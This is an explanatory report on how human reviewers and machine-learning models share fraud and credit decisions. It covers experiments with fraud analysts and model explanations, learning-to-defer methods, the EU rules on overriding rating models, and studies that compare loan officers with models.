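- Analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it.
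- The main measure was money lost, where the earlier test had counted correct decisions.
- Each condition had 500 purchases.
- Two extra conditions used fake explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

They called their measure percent dollar regret:

regret = (cost of approved fraud + cost of declined honest purchases) / value of all honest purchases

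Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counts as a $300 cost, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more criminals. An honest $100 purchase is worth $400, including $300 of future business. Declining it costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. With these values, the decision rule is to refuse a payment when the probability of fraud is above 80 / (300 + 80), or 21%.

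| Analysts saw | Regret | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 49% | 19% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49% | 12% | 2.2% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38% | 11% | 3.2% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 41% | 12% | 2.8% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 39% | 8% | 2.6% | 58 |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 39% | 10% | 1.2% | 56 |
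| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 30% | 10% | 1.6% | 62 |

None of the differences in regret was statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues still found no significant difference when they tried other plausible values for the costs.

The score's clearest effect was to shorten decisions, by 28 seconds on average (p = 0.0001), but this figure includes a 600-second penalty for every escalation. Without the penalty, decisions averaged about 44 seconds with data only and 38 seconds with the score, so around 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer escalations and only six from faster reviewing. The saving is worthwhile only if the avoided escalations were unnecessary. The experiment cannot test this because every escalated purchase counted as a correct decision.

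Real explanations slowed the analysts down, by about 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, and improved none of the outcomes. But they made the analysts more confident: analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with these explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. Asking staff whether they liked the explanations would therefore mislead a bank about whether the explanations helped.

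In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another had checked them carefully. The analysts wanted to see how accurate an explanation had been on past purchases, which would give them a reason to trust or ignore it.

All the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the time saved with the score. The shorter version published at the AAAI conference in 2024 adjusts for differences between analysts and in purchase values, but this does not remove the effect of practice. The finding that explanations slowed people down is more reliable, since practice should have made the later stages faster.

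### Why the two experiments disagree

The score reduced accuracy from 62% to 51% in 2021 but raised it from 77% to 82% in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the more realistic design, but the changes in that design had different effects.

The lower fraud rate explains why accuracy was higher overall, but it can explain why the score's effect changed direction only if it also changed how the analysts behaved. If 15% of the purchases in 2021 had been fraudulent, and analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of honest purchases, their accuracy would still have been lower with the score (about 72%) than with data only (about 77%). The analysts may have behaved differently because people who are used to rare fraud may judge badly when half the cases are fraudulent. The option to escalate may also have changed their behaviour.

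Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The 2021 result came from 200 purchases in each stage, and neither the difference in fraud caught nor the difference in honest purchases declined was significant on its own. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The 2022 experiment found better accuracy but no clear financial gain because analysts with the score declined fewer honest purchases but missed as much fraud as before, and missed fraud is the more expensive mistake. Accuracy was also a poor guide because someone who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Approving every purchase would have led to a regret of about 13% if all purchases were the same size, so the analysts did improve on that approach.

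In both experiments, the score saved time, but neither provided good evidence that explanations improve decisions beyond what the score achieves. Several of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and would presumably have liked to report that explanations help. This makes the negative result more credible.

### Analysts compared with the model

Both experiments compared analysts who had different information, and neither tested the model deciding alone. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, later calculated how the retailer's model would have done on the purchases from the 2022 experiment. They also trained new models on 1,000 of the purchases, using the same information the analysts had, to see whether such models could predict which explanations would help people.

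| Purchases from the condition with | Retailer's model alone | Retrained model | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% (8.2–17.2) | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| SHAP | 10.9% (7.8–14.2) | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% (7.5–12.1) | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| LIME | 16.4% (9.9–22.6) | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

The figures show regret (lower is better), with 90% intervals in brackets. The analysts had lower regret than the retailer's model on all four sets of purchases, though the gap was tiny on one set and the intervals overlap on all four. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially since the model and the analysts judged the same purchases. The retrained model had lower regret than the analysts on three of the four sets.

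It is more informative to look at the purchases on which the analysts and the retrained model disagreed. Martin and colleagues report these for the three conditions with real explanations. Adding the conditions together and leaving out 43 escalated purchases gives:

| | Retrained model approved | Retrained model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst approved | 1,103 purchases, 8% fraudulent | 145 purchases, 37% fraudulent |
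| Analyst declined | 119 purchases, 11% fraudulent | 88 purchases, 66% fraudulent |

The analysts' opinions were clearly informative, since fraud among the purchases that the model declined was much more common when the analyst agreed. But with a threshold of 21%, the retailer should decline both groups in the right-hand column and approve both groups in the left-hand one. So on average, it would have done better to follow the retrained model wherever the analyst and the model disagreed.

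This comparison has three weaknesses. The threshold is valid only if the groups contain purchases of similar value. Martin and colleagues chose the best of 12 model settings using the same purchases they report results on, which favors the retrained model. Counting every escalation as correct favors the analysts, although they seem to have escalated sensibly. About 35% of the purchases they escalated were fraudulent, more than twice the average rate.

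These results cover only decisions that analysts made from a screen. An analyst who phones the customer, as the senior colleagues sometimes did, gets information that retraining would not give the model. The retailer might therefore benefit more from its analysts if they made fewer decisions from the screen and phoned more customers.

### Learning to defer

The decision also depends on which analyst gets the case. In the 2021 experiment, when pairs of analysts reviewed the same purchases using only the data, they made the same decision 77% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, they agreed 63% of the time, no more than expected by chance given how many purchases they approved. Each figure comes from only about 25 purchases.

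In "learning to defer", an algorithm sends each case to the model or to a reviewer, depending on who is likely to handle it best. The retailer's system is simpler. It sends reviewers the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain, whether or not they would do any better.

Let c(i, j) be the expected cost of errors if decision-maker j handles case i, where j can be the model or a reviewer. Let x(i, j) be 1 if the case goes to that decision-maker and 0 if it does not. The algorithm chooses the assignments that minimise

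the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all cases and decision-makers

such that

- each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and
- no reviewer gets more cases than they have time for.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, have 20 minutes left in their shifts, and each review takes 20 minutes. Three payments are waiting, with these expected costs:

| Payment | Model | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | £10 | £15 |
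| 2 | £50 | £12 | £45 |
| 3 | £8 | £5 | £6 |

Ana is the best choice for every payment, and with an hour she could take all three for a total cost of £27. If she has only 20 minutes, the best plan gives her payment 2, which nobody else handles well, and gives payment 1 to Ben, for a total cost of £35. Going down the list and giving each payment to the best person still free would cost £63, because Ana would take payment 1, Ben would take payment 2 and the model would decide payment 3.

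The costs in the table are hard to calculate because the algorithm has to estimate how likely each reviewer is to make a mistake on each kind of case. Many earlier methods for teams needed every reviewer to judge every training case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one reviewer's decision per case. It trains one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether a given reviewer will be right, and a solver then assigns a whole batch of cases together. If someone is absent, a manager can change the workload limits without retraining either model.

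In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. However, the model and each analyst received about a tenth of the flagged cases, so the analysts handled around 90% of them. A bank would probably let the model decide many more, so its saving could be quite different.

### What simulated analysts can show

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for comparing these methods, with decisions by 50 simulated analysts. The cases are applications for bank accounts, not payments, and they are artificial but based on real applications.

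To simulate an analyst, the researchers start with the correct answer and change it to the wrong one with a probability that depends on the details of the application and, in many cases, on the model's score. Some simulated analysts follow the score closely, some consider only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take. The researchers tested their methods in 300 scenarios with different teams and workloads.

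With the full range of analysts, assigning flagged applications according to each analyst's predicted mistakes worked slightly worse than assigning them at random. The weighted error count was roughly 765 to 790, compared with roughly 750 to 770 for random assignment. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to reveal what each analyst was good at. A real bank would have the same problem, since a reviewer may see few frauds of any one type in a year. The predictions helped more when the analysts had simpler habits.

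The model alone had an error count of 918, so adding simulated analysts reduced it by nearly a fifth. Because the researchers chose how often the analysts would be wrong, this reduction is not evidence that people improve fraud decisions. If the researchers had chosen higher error rates, adding the analysts would have made the results worse.

Simulated analysts are useful for testing whether an assignment method works under stated assumptions. But they do not get tired, phone customers, become careless because the software sends them only difficult cases, or change their behaviour when a manager starts measuring them. Alves and colleagues say that training a system for actual use would require data from real experts.

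### When nobody learns whether the reviewer was right

Honest customers often say nothing when a bank refuses their payment, which also makes it hard to judge a reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 payments, releases 80 and refuses 20. Four of the released payments turn out to be fraudulent, so the reviewer was right about 76 of the 80. It is unknown whether the 20 refused payments were fraudulent. The reviewer's overall accuracy was 96% if all of them were and 76% if none were.

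A colleague who refuses 50 payments and releases one fraud among the other 50 has a better visible record, because 2% of the released payments are fraudulent instead of 5%. But that colleague may also have refused 30 more honest customers. A bank that ranks reviewers by the fraud they let through therefore rewards them for refusing payments.

This problem may also affect the two experiments. Jesus and colleagues had a fraud label for every purchase but do not explain where the labels came from. If an analyst refused some of these purchases in 2019 and the retailer therefore recorded them as fraud, the experiment partly measured whether people agreed with that earlier analyst.

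One partial solution is to phone a random sample of the customers whose payments a reviewer refused. This is cheaper than releasing suspicious payments to see which are fraudulent. It works fairly well for stolen cards, but less well for scams, where the victim may still believe the criminal.

The missing outcomes also distort the bank's next model. Suppose reviewers refuse 50 of 100 similar payments, including all ten frauds, and the bank records every refusal as fraud. The next model will then estimate a 50% fraud risk for such payments, when the real figure is 10%. If the software automatically declines any payment with an estimated risk above 40%, it will refuse all of them. Reviewers will no longer see these payments, so nobody will notice the mistake.

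When reviewers make the opposite error and release a fraud, a customer's complaint often corrects it. Over time this should make the model too strict. The effect is worst for groups that reviewers already treat unfairly. For example, models trained on the data behind FiFAR tend to raise more false alarms about customers aged 50 or over. If reviewers also reject many of those customers, and the bank treats the rejections as proof of fraud, the next model's training data will link that age group to fraud even more strongly.

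Learning to defer needs the same missing information, because the algorithm has to learn when each reviewer was right. A bank can reduce this problem by recording whether a customer confirmed the fraud or a reviewer only suspected it. It can then give the suspected cases less weight in training, or check a sample of them first.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, when people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many false ones, is a reasonable worry in fraud review, but neither experiment measured it directly. The analysts took part for only a few hours a week, and one said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available.

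The experiments also contained a lot of fraud. An analyst who spends 38 seconds on each purchase reviews about 95 an hour. If 15% are fraudulent, the analyst sees about 14 frauds an hour. If only 2% of flags are right, as in the calculation based on European card fraud, the analyst sees about two and has much more opportunity to become careless.

In the 2022 results, analysts caught 49% of the fraud in the first two stages but only 30% to 41% in the later conditions with real or fake explanations. The drop could reflect fatigue, but the explanations could also have distracted the analysts, or the purchases could have been harder to judge. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop from 49% to 38% with SHAP explanations is a difference of about eight cases.

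A bank could measure fatigue by mixing past payments whose outcomes are known into the normal queue and comparing how many frauds reviewers catch early and late in a shift. It should also compare busy days with quiet ones, since time pressure may cause the same mistakes as tiredness. The average number of alerts per reviewer would not be enough, because it measures only workload.

### Language models in alert review

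A language model could summarise the case behind an alert for an analyst, or it could recommend or make the decision itself. The experiments with the retailer's analysts tested lists of six inputs and involved no language model, so they cannot show whether either use would work.

The explanations made analysts more confident without making them more accurate, and a fluent summary could easily do the same, which is some reason for caution. But the explanations added material to an already full screen, while a summary could replace some of what is there.

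Martin and colleagues found some support for this idea. They trained models on the score and the six-input explanation, without the 112 inputs that describe the full purchase. With TreeInterpreter, regret was 7.2%, almost the same as the 7.1% with all the data. With SHAP it rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, and with LIME from 10.3% to 15.2%. A short explanation can therefore keep most of the useful information, but how much it keeps depends on how the software chooses what to include. These figures come from models rather than working analysts, who may need details that the explanation leaves out.

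If a language model makes the decision, the cost of its errors should be compared with that of an ordinary fraud model on the same payments. Reading the same data and writing a persuasive reason would not make its decisions better. It might improve them if it could use evidence that the fraud model does not use, such as the text of a customer's messages.

Vendors often advertise the minutes such tools save per alert, but it matters more to a bank whether its own analysts make fewer expensive mistakes with the summary than with the score alone. A test of this should use a realistic share of fraud and include some summaries with deliberate errors, to measure how often analysts check the original records and notice the errors.

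## How do banks turn a credit score into a decision, and when does a person step in?

A lender finds out only months or years later whether a decision was right. But it doesn't have to decide in seconds, so it can choose which applications a person reads. Lenders commonly set two thresholds, as the online retailer did for purchases. Software approves the applications with the lowest estimated risk, refuses those with the highest and refers the rest to staff.

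### From past loans to a probability of default

A credit model starts with a table of past loans. Each row contains what the bank knew when it made the loan, such as the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower later defaulted. Default often means being more than 90 days late, but a bank may also class a borrower as in default because it thinks full repayment is unlikely. That is a judgement, so the ECB (2026), in its guide to internal models, expects banks to check that different staff apply such labels in the same way.

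A logistic scorecard adds up a weight for each fact about the applicant and converts the total, z, into a PD:

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose every applicant's z starts at −3.0. A missed payment in the past year adds 0.8, debt payments above 40% of income add 0.5, and more than five years with the same employer subtracts 0.6. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt payments and a new job has a z of −1.7 and a PD of 15.4%. Without the missed payment, the PD would be 7.6%. Lenders often rescale the weights into whole-number points, which a loan officer can add up by hand.

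Boosted decision trees, which fraud models also use, can learn how the effect of one factor depends on another. A missed payment may matter a lot for someone with heavy debts and very little for someone with large savings. In the scorecard, a missed payment always adds 0.8 unless the modeller gives the combination its own weight. But the trees are much harder to read. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, trained a boosted model to imitate a bank's risk managers through 1,000 rounds of corrections.

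Both kinds of model can rank borrowers, but the bank still has to calibrate the ranking. It groups borrowers with similar scores into a grade and counts the defaults. If 150 of 2,000 past borrowers in a grade defaulted, the grade's PD is 7.5%. The ECB warns that reusing the training loans for this step can distort the result, especially with machine learning. The PD may be too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky, because the model fits its training loans better than new ones.

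A PD also covers a set period. The EU's capital rules use one year, but a loan may run for three. A borrower with a 3% chance of defaulting each year has about an 8.7% chance of defaulting over three years, so a bank that compares a one-year PD with the profit on a three-year loan will lend too freely. Banks may adjust the period when they use their capital models for lending decisions, if they justify and document the change.

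### Expected loss and the break-even point

Banks combine three estimates into an expected loss (EL):

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at default. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. If a borrower defaults owing €10,000 and the LGD is 45%, the bank loses €4,500. With a probability of default (PD) of 5%, the expected loss is €225.

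EAD is harder to estimate for a credit line. A company that has used €60,000 of a €100,000 limit may draw more as it runs into trouble. A bank that expects it to draw half of the unused €40,000 would set EAD at €80,000. The share of the unused amount that the bank expects the company to draw, here half, is called the credit conversion factor. In June 2026 the ECB removed its guidance on this factor because the EBA is preparing its own.

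Suppose the €10,000 loan earns €400 after the bank's other costs if the borrower repays. The bank breaks even when

(1 − PD) × 400 = PD × 4,500

which gives a PD of 400 / 4,900, or about 8.2%. This is the same rule as for refusing a payment, with €4,500 as the loss from a wrong approval and €400 as the cost of a wrong refusal. The result depends on the LGD as much as on the PD model. If a default cost €6,000 instead of €4,500, the break-even PD would fall to about 6.3%.

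### The referral band

A bank could approve everyone below 8.2% and refuse everyone above it. But an applicant at 8% and one at 9% are nearly the same to the model, and a small piece of extra information could change either decision. Suppose the bank therefore approves automatically below 6%, refuses automatically above 10% and refers the cases in between to a person. With 10,000 invented applications a month, the result might be:

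| Estimated PD | Applications | Average PD | Defaults if all approved | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | Software approves |
| 4–6% | 1,200 | 5% | 60 | Software approves |
| 6–8% | 800 | 7% | 56 | A person |
| 8–10% | 500 | 9% | 45 | A person |
| 10–12% | 400 | 11% | 44 | Software refuses |
| Above 12% | 1,100 | 20% | 220 | Software refuses |

Software decides 87% of the applications. Staff review the other 1,300, which takes 650 hours at half an hour each, or the work of four or five people. Nobody reviews the 7,200 automatic approvals, although they contain 180 future defaults, more than the 101 among the applications staff review.

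Of the 1,500 applicants whom the software refuses, 1,236 would have repaid. Refusing them all still makes financial sense, because the other 264 would cost the bank about €1.19 million and the good borrowers would earn it only €494,000. (A refused applicant may have a legal right to a human review, which would add to the workload.)

Widening the band to 4–12% would more than double the number of applications staff read, to 2,900. At the lower end, they would read 1,200 more files to look for 60 future defaults, or one in every 20. At the upper end, they would read 400 files to try to tell the 44 applicants who would default from the 356 who would repay.

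Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose a review costs €30 and staff wrongly refuse 10% of the good borrowers in the 6–10% band. If they also refuse 40% of the future defaulters, the bank makes about €74,000 a month more than it would by approving everyone in the band below 8% and refusing the rest. If they refuse only 20% of the defaulters, it makes about €17,000 a month less.

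The same figures determine how wide the band should be. A review pays for itself at any PD between about 3.8% and 10.8% with the better reviewers, but only between 7.4% and 8.3% with the weaker ones. A bank therefore can't know how wide to set its band without measuring how well its reviewers perform.

### Consumer loans and company loans

Many consumer applications never reach a person. *Fintech and traditional banks*, a set of conference slides by Cometa, describes credit decisions at fintech lenders as highly automated and those at traditional banks as a combination of models and judgement. Reliable industry-wide figures for the automated share of decisions are hard to find, and it would be hard to judge a single lender's oversight from its share without knowing its thresholds. In the example above, widening the band from 6–10% to 4–12% would lower the automated share from 87% to 71% with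 the same model and applicants.

An analyst's time is easier to justify on company loans. A €5 million loan with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40% has an expected loss of €40,000. Ten hours of an analyst's time at €60 an hour costs €600, which is small compared with that loss but more than the bank earns on the whole €10,000 consumer loan. Companies also differ in ways that a standard form doesn't capture, and a bank has far fewer companies than consumers to learn from.

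Harding and Vasconcelos describe the process at a large American commercial bank, using 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard gives each borrower a preliminary rating from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky). A risk manager then reviews the file and sets the final rating, which the bank uses to approve or refuse the loan. Separate loan officers bring in the customers. The bank judges loan officers by the number of deals they make and risk managers by how much risk the bank takes on, so the person who gains from a new deal doesn't rate it.

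The managers also considered soft information, which the bank recorded as answers to set questions. One question was how the company's management had responded to past trouble. A company got a B if, for example, it had warned the bank early and cooperated but had not acted decisively. Other questions covered the company's market outlook and whether it had a second source of money to repay the loan.

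Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, usually towards higher risk. The most common preliminary rating was 9, which managers left unchanged in 7,671 cases, raised to 10 or 11 in 3,133 and lowered to 8 or 7 in 1,304. Some changes were much larger, including from 7 to 13.

Machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mostly from financial data. This suggests that the managers followed fairly regular patterns, but the models couldn't simply replace them, because somebody would still have to answer the qualitative questions used as inputs. Some customers also appear more than 50 times, which makes the ratings easier to predict if the same company is in both the training and test sets.

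The managers departed from the scorecard less over the years. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the scorecard may have improved or the bank may have come to rely on it more. Greater reliance could involve automation bias, but the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

For a large loan, a credit committee usually makes the final decision using the rating and the analyst's written case. A bank can use expected loss to decide who must approve a loan. In an example from the ECB, a case goes to a higher level for approval if expected loss rises above a set threshold.

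### How an override works

Suppose a company's latest accounts show a large loss and the model puts it in grade 10. The analyst knows that the loss came from closing a factory and that the company has been profitable since. The analyst proposes grade 9, selects the reason code "one-off cost", attaches the recent figures and sends the proposal to someone with authority to approve it. The bank stores both grades. If the analyst had instead learned that the company was about to lose its biggest customer, the analyst would have used the same procedure to propose grade 11.

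Reason codes let the bank count how often its staff disagree with the model for each reason. If analysts keep downgrading restaurants because their leases are about to end, the bank should consider adding the time left on the lease to the model. Analysts can then spend their time on facts particular to one borrower.

A bank also limits how many grades, or notches, a person may move a rating and what share of ratings staff may change. These limits restrain staff who want a deal to go through, but they can also lead staff to use their judgement in ways that are harder to detect. At the American bank, managers could also change the balance-sheet figures entered in the scorecard, for example by using the bank's own valuation of a property. These changes altered the preliminary rating but did not appear in the researchers' data, and a bank that counts only changes to the final rating would miss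 them too.

The bank later compares both grades with actual defaults. Suppose analysts moved 400 borrowers from a grade with a PD of 3% to one with a PD of 2%. The bank should see about 12 defaults in a year if the model was right and eight if the analysts were. Such a count typically varies by about three either way by chance, so ten defaults would not show which grade was more accurate. The American bank had only 359 defaults in nine years, and Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the managers' changes made the ratings more accurate.

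### What EU capital rules require

Banks must hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their loans. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission uses its own estimates of the probability of default (PD) to calculate this requirement.

A lower PD usually means less capital, which gives a bank a reason to rate its borrowers too kindly. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation therefore sets conditions, several of which concern people:

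- The ratings must play an essential role in approving credit, so a bank cannot keep one set for its supervisor and lend on another.
- Human judgement must complement a statistical model, especially by considering information the model leaves out.
- The bank must document when staff may override a rating or its inputs, and who approves this.
- It must analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform.

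The ECB's guide recommends limits on how many notches an override can move a rating and on the share of ratings overridden, with stricter limits on changes that make a borrower look safer. Banks should also test whether the ratings were more accurate before or after the overrides. If overrides don't consistently improve accuracy, the bank should tighten its policy, and if there are very many overrides, the model itself may be flawed. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, report that the ECB has expressly described its supervisory expectations as non-binding. A bank may therefore depart from the recommended limits, but it still has to obey the regulation.

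The law requires human judgement, but the ECB is suspicious of frequent overrides. To reconcile the two, the ECB wants banks to rely more on the model when they have more relevant observations. A bank with 500,000 similar consumer loans has little reason to let staff adjust individual ratings, and the ECB expects fewer overrides there than at a bank lending to 300 shipping companies, which has good reason to allow them.

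A bank can have a low override rate and still use a great deal of human judgement, because these rules define "override" narrowly. When an analyst answers a set question about a company's management, the answer is a normal input to the rating, not an override. Where this kind of judgement is the main part of a rating, the ECB expects banks to have different analysts rate the same sample of borrowers independently. Lending to a borrower against the bank's own policy doesn't count as an override either, although the bank should record and report it.

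### Machine learning in rating models

Machine learning has spread more slowly in capital models than in fraud screening. According to the EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023), most institutions used regression for their credit-risk capital models, and only a few used decision trees or other machine learning. One reason was doubt about whether such models could meet the rules.

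The ECB (2025) clarified its position on machine learning when it revised its guide in July 2025, and the June 2026 edition has a full section on it. The ECB doesn't count logistic regression as machine learning. Boosted trees seem to qualify, since its description covers complex, non-linear models that are hard to explain. A bank has to justify the extra complexity with gains such as better accuracy. The ECB generally treats a switch from a traditional model to one that relies mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs its approval. If a model updates itself, the bank must prevent it from making material changes automatically.

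The bank should be able to show how much each factor contributes to the model's results overall and to each rating. These explanations should be accurate and give staff something to act on, such as grounds for an override. Staff should consult them before overriding a rating and should record which facts the model missed. As with other models, the ECB treats too many overrides as a warning, in this case that the model may be too complex.

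Explanations may not improve these decisions, since in the fraud experiments they made analysts slower and more confident without reducing losses. Credit analysts have more time and often more information of their own, so the result may not carry over. The ECB also expects banks to measure, where possible, how much human judgement adds to the performance of a machine-learning rating model. That measurement would be better evidence of whether human judgement helps than an explanation that staff find convincing.

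### The applicants whom nobody can check

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Its training data therefore cover the people its earlier models and staff approved, who may differ from applicants as a whole.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have a short credit history. Loan officers read their bank statements and approve the 200 with steady savings, of whom ten (5%) default. Of the other 800, 15% would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans, without the savings data, gives every applicant with a short history a PD of 5%. If the bank then approves all 1,000 automatically, it expects 50 defaults and gets 130. With the earlier figures, it loses an average of €237 per loan.

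The bank would at least notice this mistake as borrowers defaulted. If the model instead gave a group of good borrowers a PD of 15%, the bank would refuse them all and, as with wrongly refused payments, might never discover the mistake.

A bank can see when a loan officer was too lenient, because the borrower defaults, but it can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Fraud reviewers' overly harsh decisions are hidden in the same way. A downgrade is easier to check when the bank lends anyway, perhaps at a higher interest rate, because it can then see whether the borrower repays.

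Lenders have several partial remedies:

- They can look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Those loans may have had different terms, and applicants whom every lender refused have no record.
- They can approve a small random sample just above the cut-off. If the true default rate is 11%, 500 such loans would lose about €69,500 in the earlier example. The bank would learn the rate to within about 2.7 percentage points either way, barely enough to tell it from the 8.2% break-even point. It would also be lending to people who may get into trouble, which consumer law may restrict.
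- They can assign referred cases to officers at random and compare the results. Suppose one officer approves 800 of 1,000 cases and 56 default, while a stricter colleague approves 600 of a similar 1,000 and 30 default. The extra 200 approvals brought 26 extra defaults, or 13%, so the first officer is too lenient. This assumes that the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the stricter one did.

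Comparing officers costs the bank little because it requires no extra loans. But it works only inside the referral band, and the bank learns nothing from it about applicants whom the software refuses or whom both officers would turn down.

### Generative AI in credit files

Before a committee decides on a company loan, an analyst writes a credit memo that sets out the business, its accounts, its rating and the case for and against lending. A language model can draft much of the memo from the company's documents. The committee still makes the decision, but the model's draft can influence it.

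A wrong number in the draft is fairly easy to catch if each figure links to its source page, but an omission is harder to spot. If the draft leaves out that a contract with the company's largest customer ends in March, a committee that reads only the memo can't notice. The analyst might, but only after reading the documents, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

The order of the work matters too, because software that receives the model's rating first can write a fluent justification for grade 9 as readily as for grade 11. The committee may then mistake a memo that largely restates the score for a second opinion. A bank can reduce this risk by having the analyst record a provisional grade and the main concerns before opening the draft. The record would also show how often the draft changed the analyst's mind.

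Generated text can also become an input to the rating itself. Suppose software reads years of correspondence and proposes an answer to the American bank's question about how management responded to trouble. If an analyst accepts the answer, the scorecard treats the software's judgement as a person's, and the statistics show no override because the answer is a normal input. The ECB's section on machine learning doesn't mention generative AI, but its principles extend to machine learning that prepares data for a rating model. A tool that only drafts text for the committee probably falls outside the section, because it covers models that calculate capital.

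A bank could test a drafting tool on old files from companies that later defaulted and similar ones that repaid. The tool would write memos from the documents available at the time, and the bank would count how many of the warning signs in the files appeared in the memos. Without the companies that repaid, a tool that listed every conceivable risk would score well, even though a committee would soon stop reading its warnings.

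## Do loan officers who can overrule the model improve lending?

Researchers have asked whether a model lends better than people working alone, and whether it lends better with or without people who can overrule it. Loan officers who would do worse than the model on their own can still improve its results. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong and an officer working alone would get 20 wrong. If the officer reviews the model's decisions, corrects four mistakes after talking to the borrowers and wrongly reverses two correct decisions, the total falls to eight errors.

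### Machine against person

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 the lender introduced a system that made lending decisions without underwriters, the employees who assess applications and set the terms. It randomly assigned each application to either the system or an underwriter. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

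The machine's loans had a profit rate of 29.1%, about 10% higher than the 26.4% rate on the underwriters' loans. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default and paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

Applications were assigned at random, so differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap. But the profit rate covers only the loans that the lender won. Lenders compete for these loans, so charging more can raise the profit on each loan but lose business. The lower default rate suggests that the machine did more than raise prices.

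Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, used records of more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring model. It charged every borrower about the same interest rate, 24% to 25% a year, so an officer's main decision was how much to lend.

Liu trained boosted decision trees on some of the loans and then simulated reassigning the amounts of the others. Within each month, the borrower the model rated safest received the largest loan the officers had approved, the next safest received the second largest, and so on, up to the amount each borrower had requested. If officers had lent 90,000 yuan to a risky borrower and 30,000 to a safe one, for example, the rule swapped the two amounts. Total lending hardly changed, but estimated profit rose by at least 38%.

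Nobody made these loans, so Liu had to estimate the profit, which depended on how a larger loan would change a borrower's repayments. Extra money can help a business grow or leave it with more debt than it can manage. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random, and some officers lent more than others, so Liu could compare how similar groups repaid larger and smaller loans. The model only redistributed money among borrowers whom officers had already approved, so the 38% isn't evidence that it would be better at deciding whom to refuse.

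### Why people did worse with the data

To see how the officers used the data, Liu trained a model to imitate each of them. In the model that predicted repayment, 147 variables were useful, while the officers used between 25 and 56. A simple formula that adds up the variables explained almost 90% of the variation in the officers' decisions, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The officers seem to have treated each fact separately, so they would miss, for example, that a borrower's education matters more in some industries than in others.

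Officers also overreacted to striking bad figures, such as a large drop in cash flow, and gave these borrowers smaller loans than their risk justified. Liu counted a figure as striking if it was among the worst 5% for all borrowers. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8% of those who did not. This makes it a real but fairly weak warning sign. If 20% of all borrowers default, about 31% of those with a striking bad figure will.

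At the car lender, the machine's advantage was larger for complex loans. Its profit rate was 4.2 points higher than the underwriters' for borrowers who had both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points higher for other borrowers. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if default was hard to predict from the data. An underwriter may know nothing extra about such a loan, so human judgement isn't necessarily more useful there, even though people often expect it to be most useful in difficult cases.

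### Machine plus person against machine alone

A supplier that lets a customer pay after delivery is making a loan, called trade credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that used an online service called Credit2B. The service uses a neural network to predict whether each customer will pay on time, and it recommends a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, while the other half saw only the recommendation.

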